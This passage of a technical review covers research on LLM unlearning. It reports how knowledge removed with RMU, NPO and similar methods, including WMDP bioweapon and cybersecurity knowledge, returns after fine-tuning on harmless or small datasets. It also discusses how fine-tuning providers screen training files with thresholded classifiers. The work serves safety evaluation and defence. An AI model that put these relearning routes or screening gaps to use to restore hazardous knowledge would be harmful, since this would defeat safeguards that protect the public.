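where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to get the fact back.

To test whether unlearning removed facts from a model or only hid them, researchers use facts that are independent of each other. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain doesn't help you work out when Pac-Man came out. They unlearn the whole collection of facts, split it at random into two parts, T and V, retrain the model on T, and measure its accuracy on V. Retraining on all the facts would prove little, since the model could simply learn them again. But T contains nothing about V, so if accuracy on V returns, the model must have had those facts all along.

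The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and four collections: the years of 20th-century events, academic questions, WMDP questions and invented birthdays. Many WMDP questions draw on the same piece of information, so Deeb and Roger cut the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. Each run retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used four-choice questions. Besides RMU and gradient difference, they tried training the model on wrong answers. In the main results, they kept to settings that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on the retain set. Their measure is

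$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model, after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the model without unlearning, after retraining on } T}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent the recovery. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, which would make the model useless, but accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining.

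The recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge has returned, because guessing alone scores 25%. Suppose the model without unlearning scores 70% on V. An unlearned model that had really lost the facts would still score 25%, for a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to 70%.

The results differed for the invented birthdays. These could not have been in any model's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Recovery was again high after RMU, but after gradient difference and wrong-answer training it was under 35%, not far above chance. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. An earlier draft reported that these birthdays were recovered too, but its list contained some names twice with different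 birthdays. The result changed after a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to the mistake.

This exception comes from a single dataset, but it affects how to read other research. In some evaluations, researchers teach a model made-up facts and then try to remove them. A method that passes such a test may still fail to remove knowledge from pretraining, which is mostly what a provider worried about biological weapons needs to remove.

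To check their test, Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays on T. It scored at most 31.2% on V, so T reveals little about V. They then built a model known to contain hidden facts by teaching birthdays to the first half of its layers and unlearning them only in the second half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

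The test can expose hidden knowledge, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone. If retraining fails to recover the facts, they may still be in the weights in a form that this kind of retraining doesn't reach. The test also doesn't show that harmless data are enough to recover them, because T came from the same collection as V. For WMDP, that means T contains questions about weapons-related biology and hacking, which a provider's data classifier might well flag.

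### Web text and ten examples

Li and colleagues had already reported relearning in the paper that introduced CUT. They unlearned cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a collection of cybersecurity text, and its WMDP score recovered. That collection was the retain set according to the paper's text but the forget set according to the figure caption, so it is unclear whether the data were harmless.

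Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. Their unlearning methods were RMU and LLMU. LLMU is related to gradient difference. It raises the loss on forget-set text and penalises changes in the model's predictions on retain-set text.

| Model and method | WMDP subject | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After web text |
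| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr, RMU | biology | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Zephyr, LLMU | biology | 66.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |
| Llama, RMU | biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama, LLMU | biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 72.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | cybersecurity | 42.0% | 10.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama, RMU | cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% | 46.8% |

The scores after unlearning are below 25% because these models often gave no answer, which counted as wrong. The LLMU version of Zephyr answered only about 27% of the biology questions, but it got 69% of those right, slightly more than Zephyr did before unlearning. It may have answered the easier questions, but such a high score would still be unlikely if the knowledge were gone.

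Doshi and Stickland also tried to remove biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Training on web text brought the models' scores on academic biology questions back to between 59.9% and 71.3%, compared with 64.6% for Zephyr and 69.6% for Llama before unlearning. These scores are after 1,000 training steps, but in most cases 100 steps were enough for a complete recovery. General web text includes some biology, so the models may have learned a little from it, but they are unlikely to have relearned the whole subject in 100 steps.

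Łucki and colleagues used far less data. They started with the released RMU version of Zephyr, in which unlearning had cut the WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on ten examples from a retain set of general biology papers that excludes the forget-set papers. The score rose to 61.6%, and the model lost less than two points on the broad academic test. Fine-tuning on 1,000 such examples restored the hazardous knowledge completely.

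Two other versions of Zephyr went through the same test. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of forget-set answers more gently than gradient ascent does. Its WMDP score rose from 29.5% to 52.7%. The other, included for comparison, was trained to refuse. Its training used four-choice questions on the hazardous subjects and treated the correct letter as the answer to avoid, so its WMDP score also fell, to 27.9%. After ten examples it scored 57.0%. RMU held up slightly worse than this refusal training.

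*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) calls relearning a significant challenge for proprietary models that customers can fine-tune, as well as for open models. But the 2024 experiments all used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that are now several generations old.

### The October 2026 results

Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer and mostly larger models: Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, Gemma 4 with 26 billion, and Intern-S2. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. They applied nine existing unlearning methods to biology and cybersecurity separately, as comparisons for their own new method, which moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of the model.

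Jin and colleagues then trained every unlearned model, along with models that had not gone through unlearning, on 250 million tokens of text instructions from which they had removed the life-science subsets. The training updated all the weights and used the same data, order and random seed each time. They excluded any unlearned model that scored less than half of its earlier level on at least one of four general tests, which ruled out gradient ascent and one other method in every case.

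Their measure of durability is the share of the removal that survives:

$$\text{share of removal kept} = \frac{W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{tuned}}}{W_{\text{before}} - W_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

W_before is the WMDP score before unlearning, W_unlearned the score just after it, and W_tuned the score after the further training. RMU took Qwen3.5's biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, and training then raised it to 78.3%. The share kept is

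$$\frac{83.2 - 78.3}{83.2 - 44.1} = \frac{4.9}{39.1} \approx 13\%$$

By the same formula, training Zephyr on Łucki and colleagues' ten examples left about 8% of RMU's removal in place. The table gives the WMDP biology scores before and after training on the 250 million tokens and, in brackets, the share of the removal that remained.

| Unlearning method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
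| None | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 (13%) | 37.4 → 82.0 (3%) | 29.2 → 60.8 (36%) |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 → 82.2 (45%) | 66.9 → 83.0 (2%) | 28.6 → 77.4 (3%) |
| PDU | 47.8 → 81.8 (4%) | 54.8 → 82.7 (2%) | 69.4 → 78.5 (4%) |
| NPO | 76.4 → 76.0 (106%) | 76.9 → 77.6 (89%) | 65.0 → 67.8 (80%) |
| SimNPO | 76.4 → 77.5 (84%) | 74.6 → 75.6 (89%) | 64.3 → 66.9 (82%) |
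| WGA | 80.9 → 82.7 (22%) | excluded | excluded |
| SatImp | 80.4 → 82.7 (18%) | excluded | excluded |

PDU flattens the model's predictions on forget-set text while keeping its loss on the retain set below a limit. SimNPO simplifies NPO. WGA and SatImp are versions of gradient ascent that weight some tokens more than others.

Wherever a method had removed a lot of biology knowledge, most of it came back. RMU on Gemma 4 held up best but still lost nearly two-thirds of its effect. A second version of RMU, with different settings, did no better. After the same training, it scored 78.8% on biology with Qwen3.5, 81.0% with Intern-S2 and 71.5% with Gemma 4. A customer would have no reason to notice, since the RMU version of Qwen3.5 scored 82.0% on the broad academic test, against 82.2% for the version without unlearning.

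NPO and SimNPO removed little from these models, and what they removed may not have been specific to hazardous biology. This weakens the case for treating them as exceptions, although Łucki and colleagues had also found NPO the hardest method to reverse. NPO lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by 6.8 points and its broad academic score by 5.0, and further training repaired neither by much, which looks more like lasting general damage than a lasting removal. The percentage of a removal that survives further training also means little when the removal was small. For example, gradient difference kept 45% of its removal on Qwen3.5, which comes to one percentage point.

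Cybersecurity knowledge returned less fully:

| Unlearning method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.6 → 55.3 | 58.9 → 59.1 | 50.8 → 51.1 |
| RMU | 27.5 → 40.6 (56%) | 35.7 → 51.2 (33%) | 26.8 → 35.7 (63%) |
| PDU | 42.4 → 45.5 (80%) | 27.8 → 40.1 (60%) | 25.1 → 35.5 (60%) |
| NPO | 41.9 → 49.4 (52%) | 41.4 → 50.6 (47%) | 44.1 → 46.5 (64%) |
| SimNPO | 42.5 → 52.5 (34%) | 47.5 → 52.1 (60%) | 26.8 → 38.0 (53%) |

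Gradient difference is missing here because it ruined all three models. It isn't clear why cybersecurity returned less easily than biology. Jin and colleagues removed life-science material from the training data but describe no such filter for computing, which might have made cybersecurity easier to recover. More thorough unlearning can't explain cybersecurity's weaker return, because its forget set is less than a tenth the size of the biology one and its unlearning runs were much shorter. In Doshi and Stickland's older and smaller models, cybersecurity came back almost completely.

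The further training is unlikely to have taught the models most of this biology afresh, given the life-science filter on the data and gains of up to 49 points. The models without unlearning gained at most 1.1 points from the same training, which also suggests that the data contained little hazardous biology. This comparison is limited, though, because those models already answered most of the questions correctly and had little room to improve. A better control would be a model that had never been trained on this biology, given the same further training.

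The unlearning also appears to have been narrow. The second version of RMU cut Intern-S2's WMDP biology score from 83.4% to 33.3%, but its average on ten ordinary biology and health subjects fell only from 88.7% to 85.8%. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that RMU suppresses answers to the benchmark and leaves the neighbouring knowledge in place. This benefits medical customers, but it also means that very little of the model's knowledge of biology had changed.

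### From open models to a fine-tuning API

All of these experiments used open-weight models that the researchers unlearned themselves or downloaded already unlearned. In 2024 Doshi and Stickland knew of no deployed system that used LLMU or RMU. A provider that relies on refusal training alone hasn't removed any knowledge that fine-tuning could bring back, and a provider's own unlearning method might hold up better or worse than the ones tested. The results are a reason for caution about adopting unlearning as a safeguard, but they don't show that any commercial service has leaked hazardous knowledge this way.

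Li and colleagues proposed that a provider could unlearn after the customer's job, before putting the tuned model into service. This would remove anything the job had restored. But the provider would need a separate unlearning run for every tuned model, and another after each new job that started from a tuned model. Unlearning also damages related knowledge, which a virology lab or a security firm may have just paid to strengthen. And unlearning after the job offers little protection if the customer can download the tuned model and train it further.

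WMDP scores are also an imperfect measure of practical ability, though some evidence supports them. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. They did not report this comparison after relearning. They also warn that many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model can score well by recalling memorised facts without understanding them. Qwen3.5's return from 44.1% to 78.3% shows that it can again answer most of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but not that it would write a useful answer to a hazardous question.

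The October 2026 experiment differs most from ordinary use in the size of the training job. If the phone company uploads 2,000 billing conversations of 300 tokens each and trains for three epochs, the model trains on 1.8 million tokens, less than 1% of what Jin and colleagues used. A customer could still match that amount in two epochs, because a file at Microsoft's 512 MB limit holds about 130 million tokens at roughly four characters per token. Jin and colleagues also trained all the weights, whereas Microsoft's service uses LoRA, so a commercial job of the same length could have a different effect.

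The 2024 experiments suggest that a much smaller fine-tuning job can still restore the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues did it using LoRA and only ten examples, though their model was small and the examples were about biology. They also fine-tuned on samples of 5 to 1,000 Wikipedia texts, which overlap very little with hazardous knowledge, and concluded that training on unrelated data often brings unlearned knowledge back. None of these experiments used billing conversations or any other file as narrow as the phone company's.

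## Which harmless data restore knowledge, and why

Ordinary web pages and general biology papers can both bring removed knowledge back, but it is less clear why some harmless data do this better than others. One explanation is that data restore knowledge when they cover the same subject as the forget set. A newer explanation is that they restore it when their sentences are built like those in the forget set. Which explanation is right matters to the phone company, because its billing file shares no subject with anything a provider would remove but may contain thousands of questions and answers with almost the same wording.

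### A novel and its characters

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) introduced benign relearning as a separate subject of study. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it could recite them, then made it unlearn them. Next they asked GPT-4 for an essay of general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, such as their birthdays, wands and friendships, and trained the unlearned model on it. The essay contained no text from the eight paragraphs.

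The test used 15 excerpts of 80 words. The model was given the first half of each, and its continuation was compared with the real one using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The essay raised the overlap well above its level after unlearning, and the model completed at least one sentence word for word. The essay did not help a model that had never memorised the paragraphs, whose overlap was 0.145 before and 0.141 after.

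A second experiment used TOFU, a public collection of questions and answers about fictional authors. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, to unlearn ten authors, then retrained it on data that mentioned only one book by each author and asked it for the other titles. One author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". The unlearned model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". After 30 updates on data that mentioned only the first book, it gave the correct title. After 48 updates, it had begun to overfit and gave a made-up title, "Promise by the River Algiers".

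Their explanation starts from the unlearning loss, which many methods average over the tokens of each forget-set text:

$$L_u(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \ell_u(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here x is the text, |x| is its length in tokens, and ℓ_u is the method's penalty for predicting token x_i from the tokens before it. Training on this loss makes every token less likely, but it does not necessarily break the model's association between one part of a text and the next. If later training restores the model's ability to produce the beginning, the model may be able to produce the rest as well.

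The researchers tested this with lists of first names. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", made it unlearn them, and then retrained it on the same lists cut off after "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model produced it in all of its test answers after 17 updates. It did so in 23% of answers when the pair had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

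Among the other retraining texts, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, and lists of women's names restored it 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" restored it 9% of the time, the same rate as gibberish. The shared name was therefore not enough by itself, while lists that had a similar form but contained neither name had some effect.

### Three levels of relevance

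In 2025 some of the same researchers built BLUR, a benchmark that tests the role of topic more systematically (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). For each of three existing unlearning tests, they prepared three retraining sets that differ in how relevant they are to the test. For Harry Potter trivia, the most relevant set described Harry, the middle set covered wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text. For a test about famous people, the most relevant set was about films and celebrities, and the middle set was about car brands.

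The table shows how much of the original model's answers reappeared, measured by ROUGE-L. SCRUB is an unlearning method that trains a model to match its earlier predictions on the retain set and to differ from them on the forget set.

| Removed knowledge | Method | After unlearning | Most relevant | Middle | Filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
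| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Famous people | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

BLUR concludes that more relevant text restores more knowledge. Its Harry Potter results support this, but its results on famous people fit less well. Text about car brands restored about as much knowledge as text about celebrities, and filler lowered the scores slightly.

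### A rerun with equal budgets

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this pattern came from how BLUR measured recovery. BLUR trained for one epoch on each set, so larger sets produced more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training. On WMDP, the most relevant and middle sets had the same number of updates, but which one restored more knowledge depended on when in training the researchers measured it.

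They therefore trained the model on every set for the same number of updates within a given test, checked it after each update and reported the best score for each set. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. The middle sets often restored nearly as much as the most relevant ones. On Harry Potter, the only test for which they make this claim, even the Latin filler restored about as much as either.

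Reporting the best score is reasonable for estimating how much knowledge a training job could restore. It is a weaker guide to what a typical job restores, because nobody chooses when to stop a typical job by testing for removed knowledge. The rerun also left out SCRUB. The rerun's results weaken BLUR's conclusion considerably, but they don't show that topic has no effect.

### Ten fictitious authors

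To separate topic from sentence form, Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, a dataset that BLUR had left out of its retraining tests. TOFU has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictional authors. They started with a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on all the pairs and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They tested whether the model could still give an author's full name from details such as a birthplace and birth date.

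They then compared two retraining sets. One contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote. The other contained requests for full names, as the test did, but only for authors the model was supposed to remember.

To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

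$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

For example, "born in Taipei" and "born in Kuwait" are both 14 characters long, counting spaces, and six substitutions turn one into the other. Their similarity is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. For each retraining set, the researchers averaged this score over every pairing of a retraining sentence with a test sentence.

| Retraining set | Example question | Similarity to the test | Names recovered after 11, 23, 35 and 47 updates |
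| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same authors, other questions | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | 0.23 | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Other authors, same form | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei? | 0.45 | 20%, 80%, 70%, 70% |

The set that shared only the sentence form restored most of the names, while the set about the right authors restored none, even though it contained their names. Two other measures of grammatical similarity ranked the sets the same way. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. When the researchers retrained fully unlearned models, LoRA restored names faster than full fine-tuning.

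As a control, the researchers gave the same retraining to a model that had learned about only the other 190 authors. It never produced any of the ten names after retraining on either set. Neither set could teach the names, so they must have survived unlearning.

But the two sets differ in direction as well as form. Many questions in the first set go from a name to a fact, such as a birthplace, while the second set and the test both go from facts to a name. The control suggests that direction matters, because a model could read where Basil was born and still fail to name him from his birthplace. A set with other authors' names as the answers but very different wording would help separate the effect of direction from that of form.

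### Why form might matter

If two sets of data produce similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other. For a small update on the retraining data, the loss on the removed answers changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{removed}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{removed}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{retraining}}$$

where η is the learning rate. The more closely the two gradients align, the further the loss on the removed answers falls. Yoon and colleagues computed both gradients on the unlearned models and found that the set with the same form aligned much better with the removed answers than the set about the same authors did. The models' internal activations showed the same difference. This explains how the second set could restore names, but a correlation across two sets can't establish that form was the cause.

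Answers in TOFU often consist of a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. In a further experiment, unlearning raised the loss on the stock phrases faster than the loss on the names, so the model mostly learned not to begin the answer. When the researchers supplied the stock phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time.

This resembles the finding that refusal training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. In both cases, a small change at the start hides what the model would otherwise write. Training on other authors' names teaches the model to begin such answers again, and it then produces the removed names. This also fits Hu and colleagues' original idea that restoring one part of a text brings back the part that follows. The two groups differ mainly over whether the part that matters is a text's characters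 and names or its standard wording.

### Paraphrasing the forget set

If unlearning targets the wording of the forget-set questions because that wording never changes, a developer could vary it. Yoon and colleagues call this remedy syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many ways, keeping the answers the same, and discarded any version that changed the meaning or was too similar to the others. For example, one question about Basil became a statement that someone born in Kuwait City in September 1956 would later become a known author, followed by a request for the name.

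The average similarity between the retraining questions and the forget-set questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 updates of unlearning on the varied questions, retraining on other authors' names no longer brought back any of the ten. Supplying the stock phrase didn't bring them back either, which suggests that unlearning had now suppressed the names as well as the wording.

Unlearning with paraphrases also needed fewer updates and did less damage to other knowledge. A combined score for knowledge of the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions, and the score for real authors was 0.49 instead of 0.40. General world knowledge hardly changed. Paraphrases from a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B, worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, so the method need not be expensive.

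*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that better unlearning data matter as much as better algorithms, and that seemingly forgotten knowledge can resurface when someone rephrases the question.

Yoon and colleagues tested paraphrasing only against retraining questions in the original form, which is the main gap in the evidence for it. Retraining on questions about other authors in the new, varied forms would be a harder test. The stock-phrase result gives some reason to expect the names would stay hidden, but it comes from the same ten authors.

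### How far the result reaches

The main experiment uses facts that a model learned through fine-tuning on sentences with a fairly fixed pattern. Providers care more about knowledge from pretraining, which comes from many texts with many patterns. Huang and colleagues' theory of alignment dynamics, a possible explanation of benign relearning, also covers only knowledge installed by fine-tuning.

The retraining questions in Deeb and Roger's test did not match the unlearning text in form. After unlearning with gradient difference, the invented birthdays mostly stayed hidden, as the sentence-form account would predict, but facts from pretraining came back. Recovering those facts apparently did not require a close match in form.

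Yoon and colleagues ran one small test on knowledge from pretraining. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter trivia and tested it on ten questions, such as the date of Harry's birthday. Retraining on passages about Harry had little effect, although these passages fully or partly answered five of the questions. Retraining on similar questions about other stories, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, had a strong effect, and some scores were higher than before unlearning.

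A score above the original level can't come from restored knowledge alone. Llama-2-7B is a base model without chat training, so training it on question-answer pairs may have made it better at answering trivia questions in general. The passages about Harry were continuous prose and gave no training in answering questions. The result is suggestive at best, because the test had only ten questions and another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers.

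Other evidence suggests that topic does matter. Hu and colleagues retrained a model that had scored 24.7% on WMDP questions after unlearning. General background text on the same subjects raised the score to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German, while gibberish left it at 25.1%. The German text shares few characters or words with the English sentences, so similarity of form can hardly explain why it did nearly as well.

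Similarity scores don't establish why BLUR's data restored knowledge either. Yoon and colleagues scored the Harry Potter sets at 0.19 for passages about Harry, 0.18 for general text about magic and 0.18 for Latin filler. They suggest that these close scores explain why all three sets restored similar amounts. However, almost any two texts share some characters in the same order. Since Latin filler scores about as high as English prose, all three scores are probably close to the measure's minimum, and they can't show that form caused the recovery.

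How much knowledge seems to return also depends on the test. When Hu and colleagues retrained a model after RMU unlearning, its score on four-choice questions rose from 30.9% to 48.1%, close to the original 51.8%. Its written answers improved only from 1.9 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale, on which the original model scored 5.9. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports a similar gap between picking an answer letter and writing the answer out. Some studies may therefore appear to disagree about which data restore knowledge only because they measure it differently.

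Neither account yet explains why general instruction data restored so much knowledge in the October 2026 experiments. Nobody has published a study comparing the sentence forms in those data with those in the forget sets. Among 250 million tokens, some instructions would probably resemble the forget set in form by chance, and some would probably resemble it in topic. To separate the effects of topic and form, researchers would have to vary them independently, test knowledge learned in pretraining, and keep the number of updates equal.

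### Reversing the change that unlearning made

Work on simpler models suggests that topic and form may be two cases of something more general. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, each a combination of input variables that must all be true. In networks this small, researchers can read the encoded clauses from the weights. The team erased one clause, then trained the networks on other clauses that shared no variables with it.

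After erasure by gradient ascent, the missing clause came back within 60 epochs in 46% of the runs. After erasure by subtracting the weight change that training on the clause produces, it came back in 83%. The weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, so random drift is unlikely to explain the recovery. The clause never returned in this way when the researchers trained a second network to imitate the first on the other clauses only. That network's weights no longer resembled the original encoding, so there was little to restore.

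In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) studied models that store a fact as two entities and a relation, such as an author, a city and "born in". Removed facts came back through shared entities and hardly at all through shared relations. A relation is a little like a sentence form, because many unrelated facts share it, and an entity is more like a topic, so this result is the reverse of what Yoon and colleagues found.

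One possible explanation is that harmless data restore knowledge if learning them requires undoing part of what unlearning did. In Fazel and colleagues' models, removing a fact changes the numbers that represent its entities, which also damages other true facts about them. Later training repairs those facts and moves the numbers back. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, unlearning mainly damaged the standard wording, and training on other authors' names repaired it. The explanation would account for both results, but nobody has tested it on a large language model.

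Even data with no obvious connection to the removed knowledge could restore it if unlearning shifts many facts in the same direction. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar recovery without any unlearning. A one-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on facts about invented people, stopped recalling facts it had known, then recovered some of them as training continued on the new facts alone. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the lost recall. The paper also cites studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which training small networks on unrelated associations brought back forgotten ones, so the effect is not limited to language models.

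Which explanation is correct affects what a fine-tuning provider should look for in an upload. Yoon and colleagues point out that a provider can reject files about the removed subject, but harmless questions that resemble the forget set only in form are hard to pick out, and rejecting them would turn away honest customers. The phone company can't check for this resemblance itself unless the provider discloses the forget set.

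## Screening training data before a job runs

A provider's first chance to prevent either failure is when the customer uploads a training file. Providers usually rely on a data classifier, a model that scores training examples for harmful content before the job runs. Screening takes little compute, and blocking a harmful file prevents it from damaging the model. But the classifier can only detect harmful content that is in the file, and files without any can still cause both failures.

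### From scores to a rejected file

A data classifier reads one example at a time, such as a billing question and the answer the customer wants, and scores it for each category of harm. The provider sets a threshold for each category, and an example that scores above the threshold gets a flag. A further rule decides how many flags the provider will tolerate before it rejects the whole file. For a file of m examples, a simple rule is to reject if, for any category c,

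$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[s_c(x_i) > \tau_c\big] > k$$

Here s_c(x_i) is the score of example i, τ_c is the threshold, and the bracket equals 1 for a flagged example and 0 otherwise. The provider allows up to k flagged examples in each category.

The choice of k matters a lot. Suppose a classifier with a single category wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000, and the phone company uploads 2,000 billing conversations. If the provider tolerates no flags, the chance of rejecting the file is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the provider tolerates 20 flags, the file will almost never be rejected, but a file with 15 openly harmful examples will probably pass too. Qi and colleagues needed only ten such examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, although theirs made up the whole file. The 86% figure assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, but in practice they cluster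 in files about difficult subjects, so most billing files would be rejected less often and some other files much more often.

### What providers publish about their checks

Microsoft gives the fullest account of this screening in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. It says its check covers four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts and the customer pays nothing. The customer gets an error message that lists the categories, with a request to fix the data and try again. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have changed the content filters on their deployed models.

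The guide covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, all now old models. It doesn't give the severity level or the number of flagged lines that makes a job fail. When Microsoft tests finished applications for harmful output, it labels severity as very low, low, medium or high. The data check may use similar levels, with a cut-off between two of them.

In the guide to its fine-tuning service, OpenAI describes a test of the tuned model but doesn't mention that it also checks the uploaded training file. Customers learn about this check from an error message. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a message that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or is an attempt to produce outputs that violate them. "Too many" suggests that OpenAI allows some. The customer says the same file worked for GPT-3.5 and failed only with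 GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, so OpenAI may screen more strictly for newer models.

That customer had also run the file through OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service that scores text for harm. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the service for reducing unsafe content in a product's replies. The service flagged nothing in the file, even at a threshold of 0.001. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another customer describes the same experience and asks whether a hidden limit applies to the file as a whole. Microsoft's and OpenAI's checks can also give different results. Cohen (2024) reports in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* that a job on Microsoft's service failed for violence that OpenAI's classifier did not find.

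Nobody else has seen these customers' files, and some may have been less clean than their owners thought. Still, the complaints point to a trade-off. If a provider published its classifier, the phone company could find and remove a problem line before uploading, but an attacker could privately revise a file until it passed. If the provider keeps the classifier secret, both the company and the attacker have to learn from failed jobs, which the provider can at least count.

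Amazon resells other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that appears when automated tests find material "potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's third-party license terms". The page advises customers to check their data against Anthropic's usage policies and to contact support if the error persists, but it gives no categories or thresholds for the tests.

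Google Cloud's published limits for tuning its Gemini models are technical: a file of up to 1 GB, up to 10 million text examples, and up to 131,072 tokens per example. After a job, Google Cloud reports which examples it dropped and why, and the listed reasons are also technical, such as an invalid image or too many tokens. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes how the customer chooses a model and a file, adjusts some settings and starts the job, and it mentions no screening step. But this is weak evidence that Google does no screening, since OpenAI does check training data and its guide doesn't mention that either.

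### Ten harmful jobs in 10,000

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when few customers are attackers. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful, and its check catches 90% of harmful jobs but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful jobs and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged jobs are harmful.

In general, if p is the share of jobs that are harmful, d the share of harmful jobs that the check catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

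$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Catching the tenth harmful job as well would raise the share of correct flags only from 8% to 9%. The result depends heavily on how common attackers are. With 100 harmful jobs instead of 10, the same check would flag 90 of them and 99 honest ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. The four providers' guides don't give any of these figures, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for a real service.

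How serious 100 false alarms are depends on how the provider handles flagged jobs. If it rejects them all, about 11 honest customers lose a job for each attacker it stops. If its staff review them, 109 files is manageable, but the staff have to read customers' private data. Microsoft's process makes this kind of review difficult because it runs the check automatically in a private workspace for each customer and doesn't store the training data for it.

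### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between customers. If 200 of the 10,000 jobs come from biology and security firms, and 80 of the 100 false alarms fall on them, those firms face a false-alarm rate of 40%, while everyone else's is about 0.2%. A vaccine developer facing the higher rate might find the service unusable.

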